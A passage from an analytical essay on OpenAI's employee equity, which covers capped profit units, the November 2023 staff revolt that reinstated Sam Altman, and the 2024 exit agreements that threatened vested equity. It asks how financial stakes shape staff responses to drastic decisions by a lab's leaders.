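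Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and far more later, came ahead of staff in any distribution, and the nonprofit's claim to everything above the caps came last. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Microsoft had a right to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment and 49% afterwards. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that employees and other investors held their interests, alongside the nonprofit, through a holding company that owned most of the capped-profit business.

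Suppose an engineer receives units worth $500,000, with a hypothetical cap of 20 times that value, and they entitle her to 0.01% of whatever is left after Microsoft's share. If OpenAI distributes $1 billion while Microsoft is still recovering its money, Microsoft takes $750 million and she gets $25,000. Once Microsoft's share falls to 49%, the same distribution pays her $51,000. Her payments stop when they total $10 million, and the nonprofit receives her share of any later distributions.

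In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever compared OpenAI's capped equity to a bond, because the company's obligation would end once it had paid. He said that people who joined earlier had higher caps, and that the founders other than Altman also held capped equity.

The cap limited how much staff could gain from their units but not how much they could lose. Suppose an engineer's units would sell for $4 million today. If OpenAI halts its own model and the units become worthless, she loses the full $4 million, as she would with ordinary shares. If OpenAI uses its lead to gain enormous power and its value rises tenfold, ordinary shares would be worth $40 million, but the cap would limit her units to $10 million. A cap low enough to be reached would therefore reduce the temptation to support a grab for power without making a halt easier to accept. A cap of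 100 times would have made little difference to either choice for most people.

### Pay and valuation up to mid-2023

By 2023 units had become the larger part of an engineer's pay. Technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash, according to Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis for the investment-research firm Sacra. That is about $305,000 in salary and $620,000 in units. The value of the units depended on what investors thought OpenAI was worth, and employees could not spend it until someone bought their units.

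Sutskever's cash pay fell. The nonprofit's filing for 2023 listed $322,201, according to Fortune (2024), about a sixth of what he had made in 2016. The 2016 figure included a signing bonus, so his regular salary probably fell by less. But by 2023 his wealth depended mainly on OpenAI's value.

That value rose quickly. Asplund put it at $1 billion when the first outside investors came in. In October 2022 the company was discussing a valuation of nearly $20 billion with Microsoft, and by June 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT, it was worth $27 billion (Robison 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). If we ignore dilution from new units and any cap, $200,000 of units granted at the $1 billion valuation would have grown to $5.4 million.

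Employees probably made their first large sales of units in 2021. Asplund describes a secondary sale that year in which investors including Thrive Capital and Sequoia bought existing stakes. At the $86 billion valuation of a tender offer planned for late 2023, those stakes were worth 4.3 times what the investors had paid, which implies that they bought at a valuation of about $20 billion. That seems high for 2021, given the talks with Microsoft a year later. Either way, staff had learned before the end of 2023 that they could sell their units for cash.

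The new pay may also have changed who applied. Recruits in 2016 had to accept that OpenAI had no shares to offer, but by 2022 they could expect to become rich if it succeeded. If Oyer and Schaefer's account of sorting applies here, later recruits would already have been more confident in OpenAI's success than earlier ones when they joined.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave their staff ordinary equity, which has no cap, so employees' gains would keep growing with the company's value. Both labs gave their boards unusual freedom to resist pressure for profit, as the Harvard Law Review observed in *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*. This freedom protects directors who turn down profits, but it doesn't compensate staff for the money they lose as a result.

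Google DeepMind staff receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also owns a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, estimated in 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. Alphabet's profit in 2016 was around $20 billion.

If an OpenAI engineer owns $1 million of equity and the lab halts its best model and loses 80% of its value, she loses $800,000. A Google DeepMind engineer with $1 million of Alphabet stock would lose $80,000 in the same situation, assuming the lab accounts for a tenth of Alphabet's value. In this respect, Google DeepMind's pay is closer than OpenAI's to Altman's original plan, in which researchers' wealth would not depend on what they built.

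The gap has probably narrowed as Google has put AI into its search engine and other products, since a halt at the lab could now hurt those businesses too. Alphabet stock also does much less to reduce the forfeiture effect, because staff who resign still lose their unvested stock.

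## Staff reverse the removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Many of those employees were weeks away from selling part of their equity, and his dismissal had put the sale price in doubt. This is the closest precedent for how a frontier lab's staff would respond to a drastic step by its leaders.

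### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; and two researchers, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday they announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no details (Robison, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company hours later, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

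Staff had been about to sell some of their profit participation units, OpenAI's substitute for shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. Units worth $1 million at the company's April valuation would have sold for about $3.1 million. The offer was due to end in early December, and according to Fortune (2023) the buyers had not yet wired the money.

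The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. Investors had also been privately offering blocks of OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on Friday, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

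The directors resisted pressure to reinstate Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in court in 2026 (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). The merger did not happen, and the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming platform Twitch.

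On Monday 20 November Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. It also offered a job, at matching pay, to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. That day employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that the directors "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" (PYMNTS) and that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone (Gulf News). The letter soon had more than 500 signatures, and then more than 700 (Fortune (2023)). Sutskever signed it and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

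On Tuesday the board was still prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). But it agreed that day to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the crisis was over by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

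CNBC reported on 30 November that the sale was also still on track, at a valuation of around $86 billion, and that the company had extended it to 5 January 2024.

### What the directors knew and did not tell

Employees had to choose sides knowing very little about the board's reasons. Most of those reasons came out over the next two and a half years. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune (2024)). She also said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

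A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale blamed the removal on a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not on concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers and had not expected to destabilise the company, but had rushed, without warning anyone important or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, which Toner later disputed. The new board took office through the deal that brought Altman back, so it had reasons to welcome that conclusion.

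The fullest evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, which described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

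In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never had to decide who was right about Altman. The testimony about November 2023 is useful as first-hand recollection, but no court has weighed it.

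### How close this came to a decisive action

OpenAI's rules allowed its board to act against everyone's financial interests, and most of the directors who removed Altman had no money at stake. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were independent directors and held no equity. Sutskever held a stake that he testified was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The same fraction of an $86 billion company would be worth about $700 million, but this is only a rough guide to what he had in 2023 because OpenAI later issued new equity and changed its structure.

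Staff with equity then overturned the board's decision by threatening to quit. They had to choose quickly, with little information, and their choice affected both their savings and who would control a leading AI lab. Engineers ordered to carry out a decisive action would be in much the same position.

Firing a chief executive does not by itself change the course of AI for everyone, and OpenAI's board reversed its decision within a week. The directors did not tell staff that the company's models were dangerous, and if WilmerHale was right about their motives, they had no such warning to give. An engineer willing to give up her savings to prevent a catastrophe could still have signed the letter, because nobody had told her there was one to prevent. The episode shows how staff weighed their interests against a decision that nobody had explained to them, which is easier to reject than a halt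 supported by evidence.

Toner's remark about the mission is the part of this episode that most resembles a decisive action. At least one director was apparently willing to let OpenAI collapse rather than give in, and the executives found this unacceptable. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer in November 2023 was definitely no.

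Employees also had powerful allies. Investors were threatening to sue, and Microsoft had offered every employee a job. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) says that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis and that Microsoft's job guarantee made the threat believable. Staff who opposed a halt at a lab might find similar allies, because investors would usually lose money from it too, but staff who refused to help their leaders seize power might not.

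### Signing was cheaper than resigning

Altman later presented the letter as proof that his staff cared about more than money. In January 2024 he said at Davos that 97% or 98% of the company had signed, and that carrying out their threat to leave "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many of them was most of their wealth (Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). He was right about the cost of leaving, but the employees who signed did not have to leave, and signing was the most likely way to save their equity.

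Suppose an engineer has vested units worth $3 million at the tender price. She guesses that they would be worth $1 million if Altman stayed away and most of her colleagues stayed, and nothing if everyone left. If signing commits her to leaving, it pays off on average if the letter has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If she can sign and then stay, she risks very little, because OpenAI could hardly dismiss everyone who signed. She might prefer to sign in either case, even if she cared only about money.

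There is some evidence that many employees did not mean to go to Microsoft. A former employee still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), summarising Business Insider's reporting. Others said that staff were ready to quit but would have looked for jobs at other AI startups. Because the board backed down, it is unknown how many would have gone.

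### Five explanations for the letter

Money is one of at least five plausible reasons for signing. Each reason leads to a different prediction about which employees would not sign and what would have satisfied those who did.

| Main reason for signing | Who should have been least willing to sign | What should have ended the revolt |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff with little equity | A guarantee that the sale would go ahead at $86 billion |
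| Loyalty to Altman | Staff who distrusted him | Only his return |
| The board's silence | Staff who knew its reasons | A full explanation |
| Pressure from colleagues | Staff who didn't need their colleagues' goodwill | A secret vote |
| Belief that the mission needed OpenAI intact | Staff who thought another lab could do the work | A credible plan to keep the team together |

Altman's return would have satisfied people with any or all of these motives, because it also restored the sale, ended the argument and kept the team together. The board did not try any other remedy long enough to see whether it would work.

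Several employees said afterwards that money had mattered. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that nothing supported the claim that staff had backed Altman only for their financial stakes. A former employee who had signed the letter called the lawyers' statement a lie. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the former employee told a reporter, recalling many conversations about what the crisis would do to the tender offer. According to DailyAI, another employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars of equity were at stake.

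People who talk to reporters may not be typical, and both of these spoke anonymously. The signatures should be better evidence. If money was decisive, employees with little vested equity should have been less likely to sign. But if Altman's percentages are right, only about 15 to 23 people did not sign. OpenAI had grown from about 100 people in 2019 to about 770, so it must have hired far more than two dozen in the previous year. Under its usual one-year cliff, none of those recruits had any vested units, yet nearly all of them must have signed.

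Low vested equity is a poor sign that somebody had no financial motive, because new recruits could still have had a great deal to lose. For example, an engineer might have joined in April 2023, when the company was worth about $28 billion, with units worth $620,000 for each of the next four years. At the tender price, her grant would be worth about $7.6 million. None of it had vested, so she could not have sold any that winter, but she had a strong reason to want OpenAI to survive at that valuation.

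The origin of the letter is also unclear. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it, but according to a later account, it came from a group of long-serving employees who had the most influence and money at stake. In either version, people with large stakes started the letter, but that would not explain why hundreds of others signed it.

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman is that Brockman and three researchers resigned on Friday, before the staff letter existed. Microsoft had offered them nothing, and they could not know that others would follow. Any of them with unvested units was giving those up. Money is therefore a much weaker explanation for these resignations than for signing the letter on Monday, though Brockman had just lost his board seat and had his own reasons to be angry.

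Personal loyalty to Altman seems to have been weaker than the signatures suggest. The former employee who spoke about the tender offer also said that many colleagues did not really trust Altman, but thought the company would collapse unless they signed. That week staff posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", praising their colleagues rather than their chief executive. Two of the most prominent signatories, Murati and Sutskever, had spent months discussing his removal.

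**The board's silence.** Employees complained in the letter that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. Shear, whom the directors had chosen as chief executive, promised to investigate how they had handled the dismissal. The directors had a 52-page memo but gave staff hardly more than a sentence of explanation. Sutskever's fear that Altman would interfere can explain why they kept the memo secret before they acted, but their silence afterwards, when hundreds of people were deciding whom to believe, is harder to explain.

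Murati and Sutskever knew the most about the board's reasons, yet Murati's name came first on the letter and Sutskever's followed close behind. This suggests that the board's failure to explain itself was not the main reason staff signed. But both were executives who could see how fast the company was falling apart, and an ordinary engineer who had read Sutskever's memo might have acted differently. Sutskever later admitted that some of the memo rested on second-hand information he had not checked, so publishing it might have started a dispute over its accuracy.

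A lab would have a similar problem if it halted its own model because of a danger it could not safely describe. Its staff would have to trust that the danger was real while having financial reasons to doubt it.

**Pressure from colleagues.** As more employees signed the letter, it became easier to see who had not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so". Wccftech, drawing on Business Insider, reported that others had felt pressured to sign. Toner said that many employees feared Altman because they had watched him retaliate against people, according to *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*.

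Aschenbrenner said that very few people had not signed, and that the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of his team. Aschenbrenner was in his first months at the company, so he had no vested units. He did not sign, but he did not support the board either. He thought the directors should probably resign because staff no longer trusted them, and he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. His case shows that a missing signature did not necessarily mean support for the dismissal.

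After OpenAI fired him in 2024, he said that a lawyer had asked him what he was up to during the board crisis. If so, employees who feared consequences in November had some reason to. But OpenAI said it fired him for leaking, and no one has shown that Karpathy or Leike, who both left, were harmed by not signing the letter.

Pressure from colleagues can explain the last hundred signatures better than the first hundred, because the first people signed before there was a majority to give in to. They also took the greatest risk if the letter failed.

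Many employees may have believed in OpenAI's mission and thought that losing the company would be bad for the world. Toner said staff believed the only options were to restore Altman or see the company destroyed, and they didn't want it to fall apart. Murati said in June 2026 that protecting the mission and the team had guided her choices, and that the company would have "imploded" without her (The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*).

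This explanation fits poorly if staff thought the mission needed a nonprofit board that could overrule investors, because they were threatening to move the work to Microsoft, which had no such board. It fits better if they thought the mission mainly needed this group of people to stay together, since Microsoft's offer was then a reasonable second best. But according to the reports that the threat was a bluff, many employees disliked that option. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and they would have lost their equity and the tender offer by moving there. Some planned to join other startups instead, which would have broken up the team.

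Their reluctance fits the financial explanation well. Microsoft could match an engineer's future pay, but if OpenAI collapsed, she would still lose most of the value of the units she had already earned. It also fits a dislike of large companies, since many of them had left one to join a startup.

Belief in the mission and financial interest may not have been separate motives. In Bénabou's model, people whose fortunes depend on a project find reasons to think well of it. An employee with $3 million in units could come to believe sincerely that humanity needed OpenAI to survive, and report this as her only reason for signing, though others believed it before they owned any units.

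### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever is the only person who took both sides in public and later explained himself under oath. He voted to remove Altman despite having more equity at risk than almost anyone, which is hard to explain by a simple financial motive. But if the directors did not expect to destabilise the company, as WilmerHale found, he may not have thought he was risking much.

By Monday the danger to OpenAI was obvious, and Ilya Sutskever's equity, like nearly everything else, had become a reason for him to change sides. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend. His colleagues were about to leave, and the lab he had helped to found might not survive the week. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the court in 2026 he had signed the staff letter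 to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said on the stand that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in the deposition whether he was worried about losing his equity that Saturday. Sutskever said he was not. When the lawyer asked what the equity had been worth, Sutskever's own lawyer told him not to give a number.

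His answer deserves some weight because he had turned down a salary of $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and he had voted for the dismissal. But he was recalling a weekend two years earlier, and he still owned billions of dollars of OpenAI equity when he testified. He also said that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. He may have been calm on Saturday because he had not yet seen how bad things were. His answer to the lawyer does not show how he felt on Monday, when he signed.

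### Why the case cannot isolate equity

Money was probably an important reason for many of the people who signed, given the timing of the tender offer and the later accounts. But nobody can tell from this record whether the letter would have drawn 700 signatures or 300 without that motive. Nearly everyone at OpenAI had equity, so there was no similar group without it for comparison. The share sale, the board's silence and the Microsoft offer all came within four days, and each gave staff a reason to sign. And so few people refused that there is almost no difference in behavior to explain.

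OpenAI has records that could help show why employees signed. The order in which people signed would help more than the final list, because an employee who signed in the first hour probably had different reasons from one who waited until 600 colleagues had signed. A researcher could match signing times with each person's vested and unvested units, how much they had asked to sell in the tender offer, their team and their start date.

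Employees who had just passed their first anniversary on 17 November had vested a quarter of their grant, while those a few weeks short of it had vested nothing. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, so a difference in how quickly they signed would point to vested equity. Employees who joined just before and just after each jump in OpenAI's valuation can be compared in a similar way. If the company offered two engineers the same dollar amount of units, the one who joined before the jump received more units and stood to gain more from the sale.

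Both comparisons would have to use when people signed. If 98% of staff signed and 40 people had joined close enough to the cutoff to compare, we would expect fewer than one of the 40 to have refused, which is too few to reveal any effect of equity.

Even a clear result would not show what people would have done in private. An anonymous survey that weekend could have asked employees whether they wanted Altman back, and whether they would still want him back if the sale was guaranteed either way. The second question would have come closest to separating the money from their other reasons. Employees would have found it easier to answer honestly in February, after those who wanted to sell had been paid.

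## The exit agreements that put earned equity at risk, May 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff worried that their units would lose value. Six months later they learned that departing employees could lose their units, including vested ones, unless they signed a promise never to criticise OpenAI and kept that promise secret. This is the clearest example of a forfeiture effect at an AI lab, because OpenAI put the threat in writing and former employees leaked the documents.

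### How the terms worked

The 2023 contract for Aestas, the company that held employees' profit participation units, gave OpenAI control over every sale. It also contained a clawback, a term that lets a company cancel or take back equity already earned. A member who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, a promise not to sue over anything that had already happened. If she didn't sign in time, she lost all her units as of the day she left and had to return any payments she was no longer entitled to.

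According to Vox, another clause let the company reduce any dismissed employee's vested units to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". An engineer who was fired for refusing an order could therefore have lost all her vested equity, even if she never spoke to a reporter.

An employee who resigned received a letter that repeated the 60-day condition, followed by the release. In a 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) offered her no severance pay, only the right to keep her vested units if she signed. In return, she gave up her legal claims and made several promises that were not in the Aestas clause on releases.

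She agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone about OpenAI, its managers or its investors, in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The non-disparagement agreement had no end date. She also had to keep its terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. If OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could take back her units and claim damages. Disputes went to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and the loser paid the winner's legal fees.

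The release allowed her to give information to government agencies and exercise her legal right to organise with colleagues. But it would expire if she did not sign within seven days, although the Aestas contract gave her 60 days.

One former employee declined to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and wrote instead that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still have owned his units but could not have sold them.

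### What a leaver stood to lose

Suppose an engineer resigns with vested units that would sell for $2 million in the next tender offer, and unvested units worth another $1 million. She loses the unvested units whatever she does. Under the contracts, she has three choices about the vested units.

| Her choice | Her $2 million of vested units | What she may say |
|---|---|---|
| She signs and keeps quiet | She keeps them, and can sell if OpenAI lets her into a tender offer | No criticism, and nothing about the agreement |
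| She refuses to sign | She loses them after 60 days, or keeps them but cannot sell | Criticism, but no confidential information |
| She signs and later criticises OpenAI | OpenAI can reclaim them and seek damages and legal fees | She has broken her promise |

The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. If the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel her units, refusing to sign costs her $200,000 on average. In return, she gets the freedom to say things she may never want to say. She has a week to decide. Someone who is leaving because of a specific danger might risk that loss, but someone who feels only a vague unease will probably sign.

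The promise also covered anything OpenAI did after an employee left. An engineer who resigned on good terms in 2021 could not have criticised a decisive action in 2023 without putting her units at risk, even if she understood the technology better than almost anyone outside the company.

### The Vox reports and OpenAI's response

On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) that people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign the exit agreement or later broke it. Sutskever had resigned that week, along with Jan Leike, his co-lead on the superalignment team, and outsiders were wondering why people who left the company said so little.

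An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any of its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

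Piper's second investigation, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and emails. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative answered that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another representative warned a departing employee that refusing to sign could affect her equity, and added that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

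OpenAI announced that day that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described OpenAI as releasing a majority of past employees from the clauses.

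The release left some former employees' obligations unclear. In some of the emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, but the agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. One former employee, who had left when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, was released from the non-disparagement promise but apparently not from the duty to keep it secret. This person asked the company for permission before telling anyone about it.

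OpenAI also kept control over tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. But when Piper's second article came out, OpenAI had not promised to let people sell regardless of what they had signed or said, so anyone who still held units had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

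### Who knew about the clawback

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay. He and Altman both presented it as a bad clause that the leadership had overlooked and was fixing.

The signatures make this hard to accept for the company as a whole. Kwon's name and that of Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, were on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Emails to departing employees also show that the people handling departures understood the threat well enough to explain it, and to replace it with a different one when somebody hired a lawyer.

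Altman had signed the Aestas documents on 10 April 2023. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into them without his knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology but no direct answer. The signature does not prove that Altman knew about the clauses, because a chief executive can sign a long contract without reading the section on withdrawals. He did know that OpenAI had unusual power over its units, because he had told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. But cancelling all equity for safety is very different from a personnel department threatening one departing employee.

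Departing employees had to keep the terms secret, and outsiders did not hear of them for about five years. Some of Altman's defenders therefore had a weak argument when they said that a careful executive would never have approved terms this harsh because they were bound to cause a scandal. Nearly everyone who left gave up for life the right to criticise OpenAI, and OpenAI paid them nothing extra for it. An executive who knew this should have wondered why they agreed. It is still unclear how much of this Altman knew.

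His other claim, that OpenAI never took anyone's vested units, is easier to believe. Piper's second report documented threats but did not identify anyone whose units OpenAI had cancelled.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned because he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote online that the equity he stood to lose was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said that his family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

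If OpenAI's later statements are accurate, he never lost the units. But he did not know this when he refused to sign the exit agreement, so his decision is good evidence that an employee can be willing to risk most of their wealth to stay free to speak. He kept only part of that freedom, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

Kokotajlo's choice was unusual, because most of the former employees in Piper's reporting gave in under pressure. A few others also left without taking on these obligations, including Gretchen Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe, who either did not sign or never received the agreement. Anyone who never received it did not have to turn down any money.

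An employee's beliefs about AGI could also change how much the money matters to her. In an online debate about the exit agreements, one reader argued that nobody should care about wealth if AI is about to transform everything, because everyone will either die or have plenty. Others replied that a person might care about her family's life over the next few decades, want to fund safety work now, or doubt that rich people would ever let wealth stop mattering.

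If the first reader were right, equity would matter least to staff about to carry out a decisive action, since they would be the most convinced that AGI had arrived. The behavior of people who left OpenAI gives this idea little support. According to Piper, many of the company's employees believed AGI could be a decade away or less, yet most of those who left appear to have signed the exit agreements. They may not have believed it firmly enough to give up millions of dollars, or they may have had nothing they wanted to say.

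### Doubts about enforcement, and the complaint to the SEC

A court or arbitrator might well have refused to enforce the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they had already earned. The Aestas contract had also referred to a release of claims, which most people would not take to include a lifelong promise of silence. A departing employee might even have met the 60-day condition by having her own lawyer write a release without that promise.

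OpenAI could answer the first objection by arguing that keeping vested units was a real benefit, because its contracts had made them conditional on a release from the start. But it would have looked terrible if it had sued a researcher over a reasonable warning about safety. One former employee who had signed the agreement later received legal advice that the whole document was unlikely to be enforceable.

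Few people could rely on this when they had seven days to decide. A departing employee who thought she had a 90% chance of winning still risked paying OpenAI's legal fees as well as her own. OpenAI could also exclude her from a tender offer without going to arbitration.

In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 1 July letter to the agency's chair, written for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, urged the SEC to act against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged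 restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

The leaked release partly supports the allegation. A signer could still talk to an agency but waived "any monetary or other recovery" if the agency pursued a claim on her behalf. A later clause referred only to money from OpenAI, so it is debatable whether the waiver covered a reward from the SEC itself. This matters because research on corporate fraud suggests that a reward can offset what an employee risks by reporting.

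Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received the letter, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to request a copy of the new ones by 15 August (Grassley, 2024).

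Even a complete victory at the SEC would have protected only some of the relevant speech, because the agency enforces securities law. An engineer who reports that her company misled investors has a much clearer claim to the SEC's protection than one who reports that a lawful decision is dangerous.

### How many people the terms silenced

It is uncertain how many people signed, and unknown how many would otherwise have spoken. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, listed former staff and estimated that over 500 of them might have signed. Only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The list included people at the US and UK government institutes that test AI models, who might have to judge OpenAI's products. But several people on the list soon replied that they had never signed.

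Piper wrote in the discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier told her they had been released, and nobody had told her otherwise. She thought people who left before 2019 did not reliably receive the email but could get a release by asking. Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders had mutual agreements, which stayed in force.

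Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements, suggested why so few people had announced their release. Some worried about what OpenAI could still do to them, others did not want to be part of a controversy, and most were not inclined to attack their former employer anyway. He thought some had felt quite constrained by the agreement and others might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

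Another former employee, who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had signed the agreement and said that fear of losing money never affected their decisions. They had not considered that OpenAI could take back the equity or block its sale. The agreement probably still had some effect, because labs share confidential information only with people who keep their promises.

The same person thought other things did more to discourage criticism of AI labs. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered anything an employee had seen inside the company. Labs could also be less willing to work with a critic, or make life harder for her friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts.

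This former employee had sold all their equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and would have sold earlier if OpenAI had offered more chances. The company had not let them donate the units or give them to a colleague, so even someone who wanted to give up their financial interest had to wait for a tender offer.

The secrecy clause makes former employees' silence hard to interpret. Someone who said nothing critical might have been satisfied with OpenAI, afraid of losing her units or careful about confidential information, and if she had signed, she could not say so. In November 2023, former colleagues who had worked with Altman might have been able to help staff judge the board's case against him. Those who had signed could not safely have criticized him in public, and some staff may have taken their silence as a good sign.

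The clawback probably had much less effect on people who still worked at OpenAI, because many of them had not heard of it. Employees generally assumed that vested equity was theirs, and according to Vox the news caused a firestorm inside the company. Fear of this clause is therefore a poor explanation for the letter that more than 700 employees signed in 2023.

Former staff criticised OpenAI more visibly after the release. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left within several months. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them support Musk's case against the company, according to Fortune.

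The release does not explain all of this. Kokotajlo had never signed, so he could have spoken anyway. The twelve could not have objected earlier, because the restructuring plan they opposed came after the release. On the morning of 17 May, before the company had released anybody, Leike publicly accused OpenAI of moving away from a safety-focused culture.

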